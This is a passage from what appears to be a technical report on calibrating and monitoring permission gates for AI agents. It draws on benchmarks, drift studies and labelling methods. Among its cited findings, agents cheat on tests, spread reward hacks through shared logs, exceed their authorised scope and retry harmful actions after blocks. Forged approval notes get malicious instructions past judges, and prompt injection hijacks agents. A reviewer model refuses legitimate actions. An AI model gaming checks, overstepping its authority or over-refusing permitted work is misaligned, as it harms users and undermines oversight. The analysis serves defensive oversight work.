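Σ (yᵢ − m(sᵢ))², with m(sᵢ) ≤ m(sⱼ) whenever sᵢ ≤ sⱼ

The usual algorithm sorts the actions by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher rate of harm. Suppose an audit finds these rates for a gate with four risk levels:

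| Level | Harmful / audited | Observed rate | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 / 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 12 / 200 | 6% | 5.3% |
| High | 4 / 100 | 4% | 5.3% |
| Critical | 10 / 20 | 50% | 50% |

Medium and high are in the wrong order, so the method pools them into 16 out of 300. Isotonic regression can follow any rising shape, so it is also prone to fitting noise. A common rule of thumb is to use about 1,000 labelled cases, but at a 1% rate of harm only about ten of those would be harmful, and an operator probably needs many more. If the lowest-scoring group contains no harm, its fitted probability is exactly zero, and the gate would allow those actions however large the possible loss. Setting a small minimum probability avoids this.

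Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T, which divides the model's log-odds z:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. The method needs the least data because it estimates only one number, and it works well for a model whose only fault is overconfidence. It works poorly for rare harm because it leaves 0.5 fixed, and nearly all the scores that matter are far below that. For Score B, correcting 0.003 to 0.03 takes a T of about 1.7, but correcting 0.03 to 0.30 takes about 4.1, so no single temperature corrects both.

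For a new gate with a few dozen harmful examples, Platt scaling seems the sensible starting point. None of the three methods can separate actions with the same raw score. If the scorer gives the same number to deleting a scratch file and deleting a production database, both will get the same probability.

### Calibration on agent benchmarks

*NEXUS* is a rare test of these methods on agent actions. Its raw score comes from a logistic regression on nine features of a plan, such as the number of steps and whether any of them deletes data. The researchers fitted the correction on about 60 of their 428 synthetic cases. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013, the 6.5-fold improvement mentioned earlier, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.012. They chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression might overfit so few cases. They also describe Platt scaling's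 error as the lowest, although isotonic regression's is slightly lower in their own table. A difference of 0.001 on so small a set doesn't favour either method.

The size of the test set is also unclear. The paper gives 300 cases for training, 63 for validation and 128 for testing, 491 in total. Of the 128 test cases, 103 (about 80%) were unsafe, so a probability fitted to such a set would be far too high in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of an operator's plans are harmful and they differ from the test cases only in that rate. Elkan's adjustment then divides the odds of harm by about 400, so a NEXUS score of 0.75 corresponds to a risk of about 0.7%. An operator who takes a calibrated scorer from a benchmark has to make this correction before comparing its output with a cost ratio.

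In NEXUS, fixed rules caught the unsafe plans, and the calibrated score mainly determined whether the gate blocked a plan or asked the user when exactly one critical rule fired. The score changed 35 cases from asking to blocking, all correctly, but didn't change how many unsafe plans the gate caught.

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores calls to an agent's installable skills. It combines a fixed score for what a skill can do with a score for how risky the call looks in context, including whether untrusted content led to it. On unfamiliar prompt-injection attacks, in which planted text hijacks the agent, the combined score identified high-risk calls somewhat better than the contextual score alone. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.439 for the combined score and 0.405 for the contextual score, while guessing would give 0.364.

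The STARS results on calibration are hard to use. The benchmark has 3,000 records but no observed outcomes, so the researchers built each target from a label (0 for allow, 0.5 for escalate and 1 for block) and adjusted it with hand-written rules. A well-calibrated score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an "escalate" label, and calls with that score needn't cause harm half the time. The results also conflict. On familiar kinds of calls, the main text reports that combining the scores raised the calibration error from 0.216 to 0.277, while an appendix gives 0.244 for the contextual score and 0.081 for the combined one. The two analyses appear to use different weights. Since the researchers chose the weights mainly for ranking, an operator who combines scores this way should fit a calibration curve to the combined score.

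### Adding consequences and choosing a check

The cost rule needs an estimate of L as well as a probability, because L differs between actions. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that estimates two quantities for every call. These are p, the calibrated probability that the action is wrong, and c, the consequence if it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here c measures harm, unlike the review cost c in the earlier threshold formula. The gate calculates c by multiplying a fixed severity for the tool, based on properties such as write access and data sensitivity, by a factor for the scope of the call, such as the number of records involved. Expected harm is then p × c.

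CASEL chooses among six responses: run the action, verify it with another check, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, seek human approval, or abstain. Reversibility limits the choice. A sandbox is available for changes that the agent can undo or rehearse, but never for an irreversible commitment. Among the responses that remain, the gate picks the one with the lowest cost,

J(m) = γₘ·p·c + λ·k(m) + μ·q(m)

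Here γₘ is the share of errors that survive response m, k is its computing cost, q is the burden on the user, and λ and μ put those costs on the same scale as harm. The simulation assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. With the paper's standard cost weights, three calls that are equally likely to be wrong get three different responses:

| Call, each with p = 0.20 | c | Run | Verify | Sandbox | Approve | Choice |
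|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – | Run |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | – | Sandbox |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 0.06 | Approve |

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate in a simulation, which they repeated 20 times with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each. They counted a task, or trajectory, as harmful if at least one action failed with a true consequence of 0.45 or more. Every version below used the same amount of computing, except the run with no gate.

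| Gate | Harmful trajectories | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.76% | 0% |
| Ranks actions by p alone | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Ranks actions by p × c | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with raw scores | 8.22% | 8.4% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget per task | 11.82% | 4.3% |

Most of the improvement came from considering consequences and from having strong checks available. Simple ranking by p × c produced less harm than CASEL but required about 45% more approvals. The risk budget made results worse because the gate used its checks on low-risk actions near the end of a task once the budget had run out.

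Using raw scores raised the harmful share only from 7.02% to 8.22%, but this comparison may understate how much calibration matters. The researchers adjusted each version's cost weights until its computing cost matched the others, which can cancel much of an overall error in the probabilities. In a separate test, closer to what an operator would face, they halved the estimated probabilities, and harmful trajectories rose to 16.6%. In the formula for J, halving p has the same effect on the gate's choices as doubling the cost of every check, so more actions run unchecked. The same would happen if a gate kept its settings while its probabilities became too low.

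All of these figures depend on how effective each check is assumed to be. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of errors, whereas Anthropic's paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Halving the effectiveness of every check raised CASEL's harmful share to 21.0%. The percentages almost certainly won't carry over to real agents, though the ordering of the gates may.

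### Setting the threshold

If the operator trusts the probabilities, the first threshold follows from the ratio of costs. CASEL includes an optional rule for operators who want statistical assurance first. The researchers turned this rule off in the main comparison and tested it separately.

The operator chooses a maximum average loss ε for actions that run unchecked, and a list of K candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the operator takes the n labelled actions that the gate would have run, computes their average loss R, and accepts the candidate only if

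R + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and allows for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold keeps the true average loss at or below ε. This guarantee is stronger than the one from conformal risk control, which also sets a threshold from past losses but bounds the loss only on average across samples. The operator then uses the highest accepted threshold, which lets the most actions run unchecked.

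The rule needs a lot of data. With 20 candidates, δ at 0.1 and 40,000 labelled records, it accepted a threshold in every run only when the limit was at least 0.014, although the true loss was 0.0035. The margin, about 0.010, made up most of the difference. Halving the margin takes four times the data, so with 160,000 records the lowest limit fell to 0.009. The records must also be independent, so the researchers took only one action from each task.

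In the running example, 400 audited calls a week would take 100 weeks to reach 40,000. Even if the gate ran every audited call, a year of audits would leave a margin of about 1.1%, which is more than the 1% rate of harm with no gate. When each outcome is either harmful or harmless, an exact binomial bound can require far fewer audited calls than Hoeffding's inequality because it takes into account that harm is rare. If the gate would have run 400 audited calls and none was harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 8.1% with Hoeffding and 1.3% with the binomial bound, with the same allowance for 20 candidates. Both bounds assume that future actions come from the same distribution as the audited ones, so neither holds under drift.

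Meta set a threshold much less formally. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk code changes without waiting for a human reviewer. A machine-learning model scores each change, mainly for the chance that it will cause a production incident, and the change must also pass a language model's review and other checks. Meta expresses the threshold as a percentile. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes and the safest 20% of bot-written changes qualify. For certain automated tasks with a clean 60-day record, the safest 50% qualify.

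The company started cautiously and later relaxed a threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile while it monitored incidents and reverts (changes that engineers later undo). RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible changes. Changes that went through it had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. However, RADAR handles the changes that look safest, so its rates should be lower anyway. Adams and colleagues give these figures for all 535,000 reviewed changes together. They don't report separate rates from before and after the company relaxed the threshold, or a statistical test of the effect.

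A percentile threshold, like the VA's practice of flagging a tenth of its patients, fixes the workload but lets the risk at the cut-off change. The average incident rate among approved changes is also a poor guide to whether the threshold can be relaxed. In the running example, the 9,500 calls that score below 0.05 have an average risk of 0.3%, but the 500 nearest the threshold have a risk of 3%. Before relaxing a threshold, an operator needs to know the rate of harm among the additional actions that the new setting would approve.

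## What changes in an agent deployment, and how far gate errors move

A score and threshold are fitted to one agent, one set of tools and one group of users. Operators usually know when one of these changes, so keeping a dated log takes little effort and makes later errors much easier to explain. The table lists the changes to record and the kind of drift each one mainly causes.

| Change | Main effect | Arrival |
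|---|---|---|
| Agent model | Rate of harm, often the mix of actions too | Abrupt |
| Reviewer model (the model inside the gate) | Same actions, but a given score or verdict now means something else | Abrupt |
| Prompt or policy text | Rate of harm; also the relation between features and harm, if the text redefines what users authorise | Abrupt |
| Tools | Mix; also the relation, if a familiar call becomes more damaging | Abrupt |
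| Permission rules | Mix of actions that reach the gate | Gradual as users add rules, abrupt when a vendor changes a default |
| Tasks | Mix | Gradual, or abrupt when a new team joins |
| Users | Rate and mix | Gradual, or abrupt at a rollout |
| Attackers | Rate, then the relation as they learn to disguise harmful calls | Abrupt |

The operator doesn't control all of these changes and may hear about some late. When Anthropic published a comparison of its gate with OpenAI's in August 2026, it warned in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before.

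### How often agents cause harm

Agent models differ widely in how often they misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Switching from Astra to Neon would therefore multiply the odds of cheating by about 11, from 0.0081 to 0.087. If the odds of harm rose by the same factor, the calibration intercept would move by about 2.4, the natural logarithm of that factor.

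If that happened in the running example and nothing else changed, the rate of harm would rise from 1% to 9.8%, or about 980 harmful calls a week. The gate's false-negative rate would stay at 30%, but it would let through about 295 harmful calls a week instead of 30. Of the calls with a score of 0.03, 25% would be harmful. The gate would still allow all of these calls, about 590 a week, which would cost roughly 2,400 units more than reviewing them.

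Cheating is only a proxy for harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. Most operators would call that harmful, but they might not call gaming a test score harmful. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a definition closer to harm in its own evaluations, counting an agent as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan's percentages also count whole runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and a run can contain many calls. The factor of 11 shows how big a jump an operator should be ready for, but correcting the scores by that amount without auditing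 the new agent would be a mistake.

Prompt text can have effects of a similar size. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but cheating rose in four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. If an operator made a similar edit, the mix of harmful calls would change and their rate would fall.

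The rate of harm can also jump even if the model, prompt and tools stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to fool the test could pass it. Although the instructions forbade this, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

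Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, even though the record nearly always marked that attempt as rejected. A gate could have the same problem if it blocks a harmful call but leaves it in a log that other agents read. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

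Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the theorem trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the swarm went on to "solve" all 34 remaining problems.

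The table puts these changes on the scale of the calibration intercept. A negative shift means that the old scores become too high.

| Change | Rate of cheating | Odds multiplied by | Intercept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Neon (Gray Swan) | 0.8% to 8.0% | 11 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Gemini 4 Neon (Gray Swan) | 18.6% to 8.0% | 0.38 | −1.0 |
| Strict prompt against cheating (Kouremetis) | 33.0% to 8.5% | 0.19 | −1.7 |
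| One sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted (Vaid) | 6% to 44% | 13 | +2.5 |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in view (Vaid) | Ten comparisons pooled | 119 | +4.8 |

Google released the two Gemini models within a week of each other, so even a routine upgrade from the same developer can make a score noticeably wrong.

### What a block means when the rate changes

A change in the rate of harm also changes how reliable a gate's verdicts are. With auto mode's false-negative rate of 17% and false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 68% of blocked calls are harmful in the running example, where 1 call in 100 is harmful. If only 1 call in 1,000 were harmful, that proportion would fall to about 17% (the match with the false-negative rate is a coincidence), because out of a million calls the gate would block 830 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 3,996 harmless ones. An operator who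 switched to an agent that makes fewer harmful calls would therefore see a larger proportion of wrong blocks, even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

### What reaches the gate

The rate at the gate also depends on which calls reach it. In Claude Code, users can write allow-rules, which let particular commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules permit an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

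If allow-rules in the running example began to exempt 5,000 of the 10,000 weekly calls, and only 10 of those were harmful, the other 5,000 calls would still go through the gate. Of these, 90 would be harmful, so the rate at the gate would rise from 1% to 1.8%. Someone who watched only the gate might conclude that the agent had become more dangerous, even though it still made 100 harmful calls a week. An audit of only the calls that reached the gate would also miss the 10 harmful calls that were exempted.

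A new default setting can change the mix of calls a classifier receives from one day to the next. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, so when Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, commands that those rules had exempted began to reach its classifier. Version 2.1.283 later extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

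### The same gate on harder work

The largest measured differences come from testing the same gate on different work. For the stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, researchers gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests in April 2026, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. They deliberately made many requests vague and placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them exceeded what the user had authorised.

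Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the requests on a later version of Claude Code. The table compares both tests with Anthropic's own figures.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures, March 2026 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Stress test, April, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
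| Stress test, April, actions the classifier saw | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Same requests, later version | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| The later version's actions, with the rules spelled out | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

Part of the 81.0% comes from actions the classifier never saw. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits inside the project folder. Some of the files recorded which jobs were running or which objects were in storage, so editing them amounted to cancelling a job or deleting an object. The agent often did this when it couldn't find the command it expected, so removing a tool from an agent can lead it to take harmful actions that the gate doesn't check.

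Even on the actions it saw, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two sets of actions involved different kinds of harm. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which someone had noticed the overreach. In the stress test, harm often depended on who owned a job or which system it belonged to. Yang and colleagues examined the 143 harmful actions that three coding agents proposed in their own runs, and found that 132 broke rules the reviewer could not have known, because neither the request nor any earlier tool output had stated them. The share of harmful actions in the stress test, which was more than half, can't explain the gap, since a false-negative rate counts only harmful actions.

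A company's overall miss rate will depend on its mix of harmful actions. If a tenth of them resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, auto mode would miss about 23% overall. If half resembled the stress test, it would miss about 49%.

The verdicts also stop separating harmful actions from harmless ones on this work. In the stress test, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions and 31.9% of the harmless ones. If 1% of actions were harmful, a blocked action would be harmful about 0.9% of the time, slightly less often than an average action. An operator who had given "blocked" a probability of 68%, based on Anthropic's figures, would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than 70. Multiplying all the odds by one constant can't restore the separation.

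Gates for agents that operate a desktop computer show the same sensitivity. For *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) collected 324 proposed actions, which human annotators labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best gate they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time overall. It made no mistakes on 49 harmless actions from ordinary tasks. On 58 actions from tasks altered to include a hidden hazard, such as browsing history that the agent should leave alone, it was right only half the time. When the same model guarded an agent through 45 complete tasks of this kind, the share completed unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%.

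They also tested DeAction, a gate that other researchers had built and evaluated on their own benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model in both tests, its accuracy was 84% on the original benchmark and 58% on OSGuard. Some of that drop may come from the labels, because OSGuard has three categories and the original benchmark had only two, aligned and misaligned. But DeAction recognised only 21% of OSGuard's unsafe actions, which the difference in labelling is unlikely to explain fully. Operators should expect a gate's accuracy in their own deployment to differ from the published figure.

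### Wording and reviewer models

Yang and colleagues also separated the effect of wording from that of the reviewer. They recorded the actions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, then resubmitted them to the reviewers without running them. In one test, they added to each request a sentence stating which items the agent could touch. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-positive rate from 42% to 2%. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%. They took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so a company's own policy would probably help less.

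The agents' behaviour also changed. When all three started the tasks from scratch with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. One edit to a policy can therefore change both the rate of harm and the gate's error rates, so an audit done before the edit may no longer be accurate for either.

How users phrase their requests matters for the same reason. When a request named its target, the agents almost never proposed an out-of-scope action. Among requests that gave a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", 31% of those sent to Claude Code and 75% of those sent to Codex led to at least one out-of-scope proposal. A rollout to users who write vaguer requests could raise the rate of harm without any change to the software.

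A stronger reviewer from the same vendor didn't reliably help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. In Claude Code, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the new reviewer refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 legitimate actions from another benchmark, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. An operator who tested the new reviewer only on harmful actions would have missed this increase.

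### One gate over time

All these results compare different workloads, models or versions, so they show how much a gate's errors can change but not how quickly they change in a real deployment. No published study seems to have followed one gate through months of ordinary use, as researchers have done with hospital risk scores. Apollo Research did retest auto mode, but it measured a deliberate improvement against synthetic attacks.

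The nearest thing to a follow-up is Yang and colleagues' repeat of the stress test. Between April and November, the classifier's miss rate fell from 70.3% to 54%, and its false-positive rate rose from 31.9% to 37%. The lower miss rate isn't good evidence of improvement, because the later test had only 24 harmful actions and its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 72%, which includes the earlier figure. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier missed 10 in one run and 16 in the other.

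The agent model had changed too, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the classifier was classifying different actions. In April, 57% of them were harmful, compared with 32% in the later test. A language model had labelled the April actions, whereas Yang and colleagues labelled the later ones by comparing each action's targets with a fixed answer key. To measure drift in the gate itself, researchers would need to run the same labelled actions through every new version several times.

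### How agents differ from clinics

Clinical scores usually drift more slowly. EuroSCORE's average error moved by roughly 0.7 on the log-odds scale in ten years, and the VA's hospitalisation score moved by about 0.2 in the one year it changed abruptly. Switching from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Neon corresponds to a move of 2.4, and an operator could do it in an afternoon. Operators also have frequent opportunities to switch. Gray Swan lists four new models from Google and OpenAI between 12 and 18 November 2026. Gates change quickly too, with Claude Code going from version 2.1.205 in July to 2.1.311 in Yang and colleagues' tests. Yearly recalibration, like the VA's for its mortality model, would be far too infrequent.

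Labels are also less certain for agents, because whether an agent exceeded its instructions is often a matter of judgement, while a hospital knows whether a patient died. In the April stress test, a human annotator agreed with the language-model judge on 44 of 50 actions, even though both had the answer key. Agents are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can run the same task again with a different gate or with none, which they can't do with a patient's hospital stay.

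The biggest difference may be that agents and attackers respond to the gate. Doctors also respond to clinical scores, by treating the patients a score flags, but patients rarely try to get past one. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) took 35 malicious instructions and added a short note to each claiming that an administrator had approved it. The share that got through rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models that judged them. These were bare instructions rather than full tool calls, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a deployed gate. But the result shows how a threshold that works on ordinary traffic can fail once attackers learn which claims get an instruction approved.

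A gate can change how an agent behaves even when the attack stays the same. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks containing planted instructions, once with a gate and once without. A strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only when the gate was present. A more lenient gate stopped 29, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Ray attributes them to the agent proposing a different action after a block, which can also be harmful.

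Ray also proves that two agents can behave identically and receive identical scores without a gate, yet need different amounts of blocking to stay safe. They differ in how they respond to a block, after which one gives up and the other tries another harmful action. An operator can't tell them apart using records from before the gate was installed, and so has to collect outcomes while the gate is running.

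## Collecting outcomes when the gate hides them

A gate changes the outcome data its operator needs to check it. If the gate blocks a call, nobody learns what the call would have done. If it escalates the call, a reviewer may refuse or rewrite it, so the outcome partly reflects the reviewer's decision. If it allows the call, any harm may take weeks to surface. For example, if an agent deletes a backup, nobody may notice until someone needs it a month later.

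Counting blocked actions doesn't reveal whether they would have caused harm. The gate in *POLAR* (2026) blocked 1,745 proposed actions in tests on retail, airline and telecom tasks, but nobody independently labelled them as harmful or benign. The paper acknowledges that the count therefore doesn't show how much harm the gate prevented.

The way an operator records blocked calls can make a correct score look badly wrong. Suppose the gate in the running example uses Score A and blocks all 500 calls that score 0.05 or more, 70 of which are harmful. The other 9,500 calls run, and 30 of them cause harm.

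| How the operator records blocked calls | Harms counted | Harms expected | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As harmless | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| As harmful | 530 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Leaves them out | 30 | 30 | 1 |

Recording blocked calls as harmless makes the scores look more than three times too high. If the operator corrects this by dividing every call's odds by the same factor, the 400 calls that scored 0.10 drop to about 0.03 and start to run, including 40 harmful ones. Recording blocked calls as harmful makes the scores look too low. The same kind of correction then pushes the calls that scored 0.03 over the threshold, so the gate blocks 1,000 calls the next week. If the operator repeats the correction, the gate blocks 3,000 the week after that, even though the agent hasn't changed.

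### Scores that change their own outcomes

Hospitals met this problem first. Doctors treat the patients whom a score flags, and the treatment prevents some of the predicted events. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in the title of a 2019 paper that prognostic models "will be victims of their own success". Jenkins and colleagues summarise their argument as saying that using a model changes its data and performance, and that the model can become hazardous if nobody monitors it. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, add that refitting a score to the altered outcomes can itself cause miscalibration.

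Hidden outcomes may have only a modest effect on retraining when the model drives a clinical alert, because an alert often doesn't change what happens to the patient. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which predicts when ward patients at a Toronto hospital will deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The results most resembled a simulation in which an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. In that simulation, each retraining changed the model's c statistic by less than 0.02, although the changes added up over time. A gate that blocks a harmful call prevents the harm every time, so it hides far more outcomes than CHARTwatch does.

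Some clinical predictions help cause the outcome they predict. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. If doctors believe it and give only palliative care, the patient may die for lack of treatment, and the record then shows the prediction as correct. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays by changing the labels of patients the model had wrongly flagged. When doctors always followed the model, its false-positive rate kept climbing with each update, while its c statistic stayed about the same. In one test, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one refitted every year on the altered labels.

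An operator who treats every block as a confirmed harm creates the same loop. Adam and colleagues found that the best practical remedy was to drop every case the model had flagged from the data used to update it. For a gate, that means leaving out the blocked calls, as in the last row of the table.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that untreated patients are enough to monitor calibration if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. They are also enough if the two are related but the resulting bias stays constant over time. A gate with a fixed threshold meets the first condition for the calls it allows, because only the score decides which calls run. Human reviewers violate this condition when they use information that the score lacks,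 because the escalated calls they approve are then safer than the ones they refuse.

Allowed calls still provide no information about scores above the threshold. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below it. This treatment pattern greatly delayed the alarm when risk changed mainly among high-risk patients. If blocked calls become safer, the operator loses only some useful work and reviewers' time, but has no way to notice. If they become more dangerous, the gate still stops them, so not knowing about the change causes harm only when the operator raises the threshold.

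### Why approvals are poor labels

The best evidence against using human judgements on escalated calls as outcome labels is Anthropic's experiment, in which only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The command appeared only in the prompt's false text, so nothing dangerous could run, whatever they chose.

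In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose reviewers in the running example refuse 3% of 10,000 calls and catch harmful ones at the testers' rate. They would refuse 300 calls, about 14 of them harmful, and approve the other 86 harmful calls. An operator who counted every refusal as a harm would estimate three times the true number of harmful calls, and more than 95% of the calls counted would be harmless. The approval rate and the testers' catch rate come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough guide.

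The labels also drift as reviewers tire. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% later. If users began to work in longer sessions, they could refuse two-thirds fewer harmful calls even though the agent's behaviour hadn't changed, and the operator might mistake the drop for an improvement.

Approvals are least useful for finding what the gate misses. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed the other 116. Testers refused 143 commands, but only six of those were among the 116, so they caught about 5% of the classifier's misses.

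### Better sources of labels

Careful expert review gives the strongest labels, and it works for blocked calls too, because an expert can often tell from the user's request and the proposed call whether the agent exceeded its authority. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a protocol for judging whether agents damaged correct work. Two experts independently examine 60 agent runs, chosen to cover every type of task and outcome. They inspect the final state of the system and quote the evidence for each label, without seeing which agent did the work or the result of the automated evaluation. Experts reviewing a gate's decisions also shouldn't see its risk score or verdict, since a high score could lead them to label a doubtful call harmful.

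Medicine has a similar routine. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to check a heart-attack score that three English hospitals used. Two investigators judge each diagnosis without seeing the score, and a third settles disagreements. Theוprotocol also counts any heart attack within 30 days of the visit. An operator needs a follow-up period too, because otherwise the most recent calls will look safest when their harms have simply had less time to come to light. If only half of all harms come to light within a week, an operator who finalizes the labels after seven days will get an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated score.

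The operator can also replay a call in a sandbox, running it on a copy of the system and recording what changes. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a gate that checks calls against a formal policy, reports a replay of episodes in which agents had worked without the gate. The replay found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something. With the gate on, in two versions of the test, it stopped 1,702 calls. The number of blocks was therefore a poor guide to the number of damaging calls prevented, perhaps partly because agents try again after a block. Replay shows direct effects well, but a copy may lack the permissions, data or outside services that made the original call dangerous.

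Incident logs record real damage, but only from calls that ran and only if someone noticed. They can't be used to estimate the rate of harm without a random sample as well. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, scoring the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. User reports are even weaker evidence because people report what they see and what annoys them, so a deleted file is more likely to prompt a complaint than a password that the agent copied into a public log.

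Model judges are the cheapest source of labels and can label every call, but their accuracy depends on the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared them with the majority vote of three people on 200 coding-agent cases. The judges agreed closely with people on concrete checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to determine whether an agent had followed its instructions over a long log. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), people agreed with the judge on 97% of decisions about whether an agent had exceeded its authority. Even a 3% error rate can be a problem when harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 ordinary calls and 100 harmful ones in a week. A judge that was wrong about 3% of the ordinary calls would label 300 of them harmful.

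Harmful side effects are harder to judge. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) provides expert labels for more than 1,300 runs by web agents, including whether each run caused unintended side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several language-model judges on 292 of these runs. The judges' F1 for side effects was only 27% to 34%, where 100% means finding every side effect with no false alarms. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the exact figures are uncertain.

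### A weighted audit

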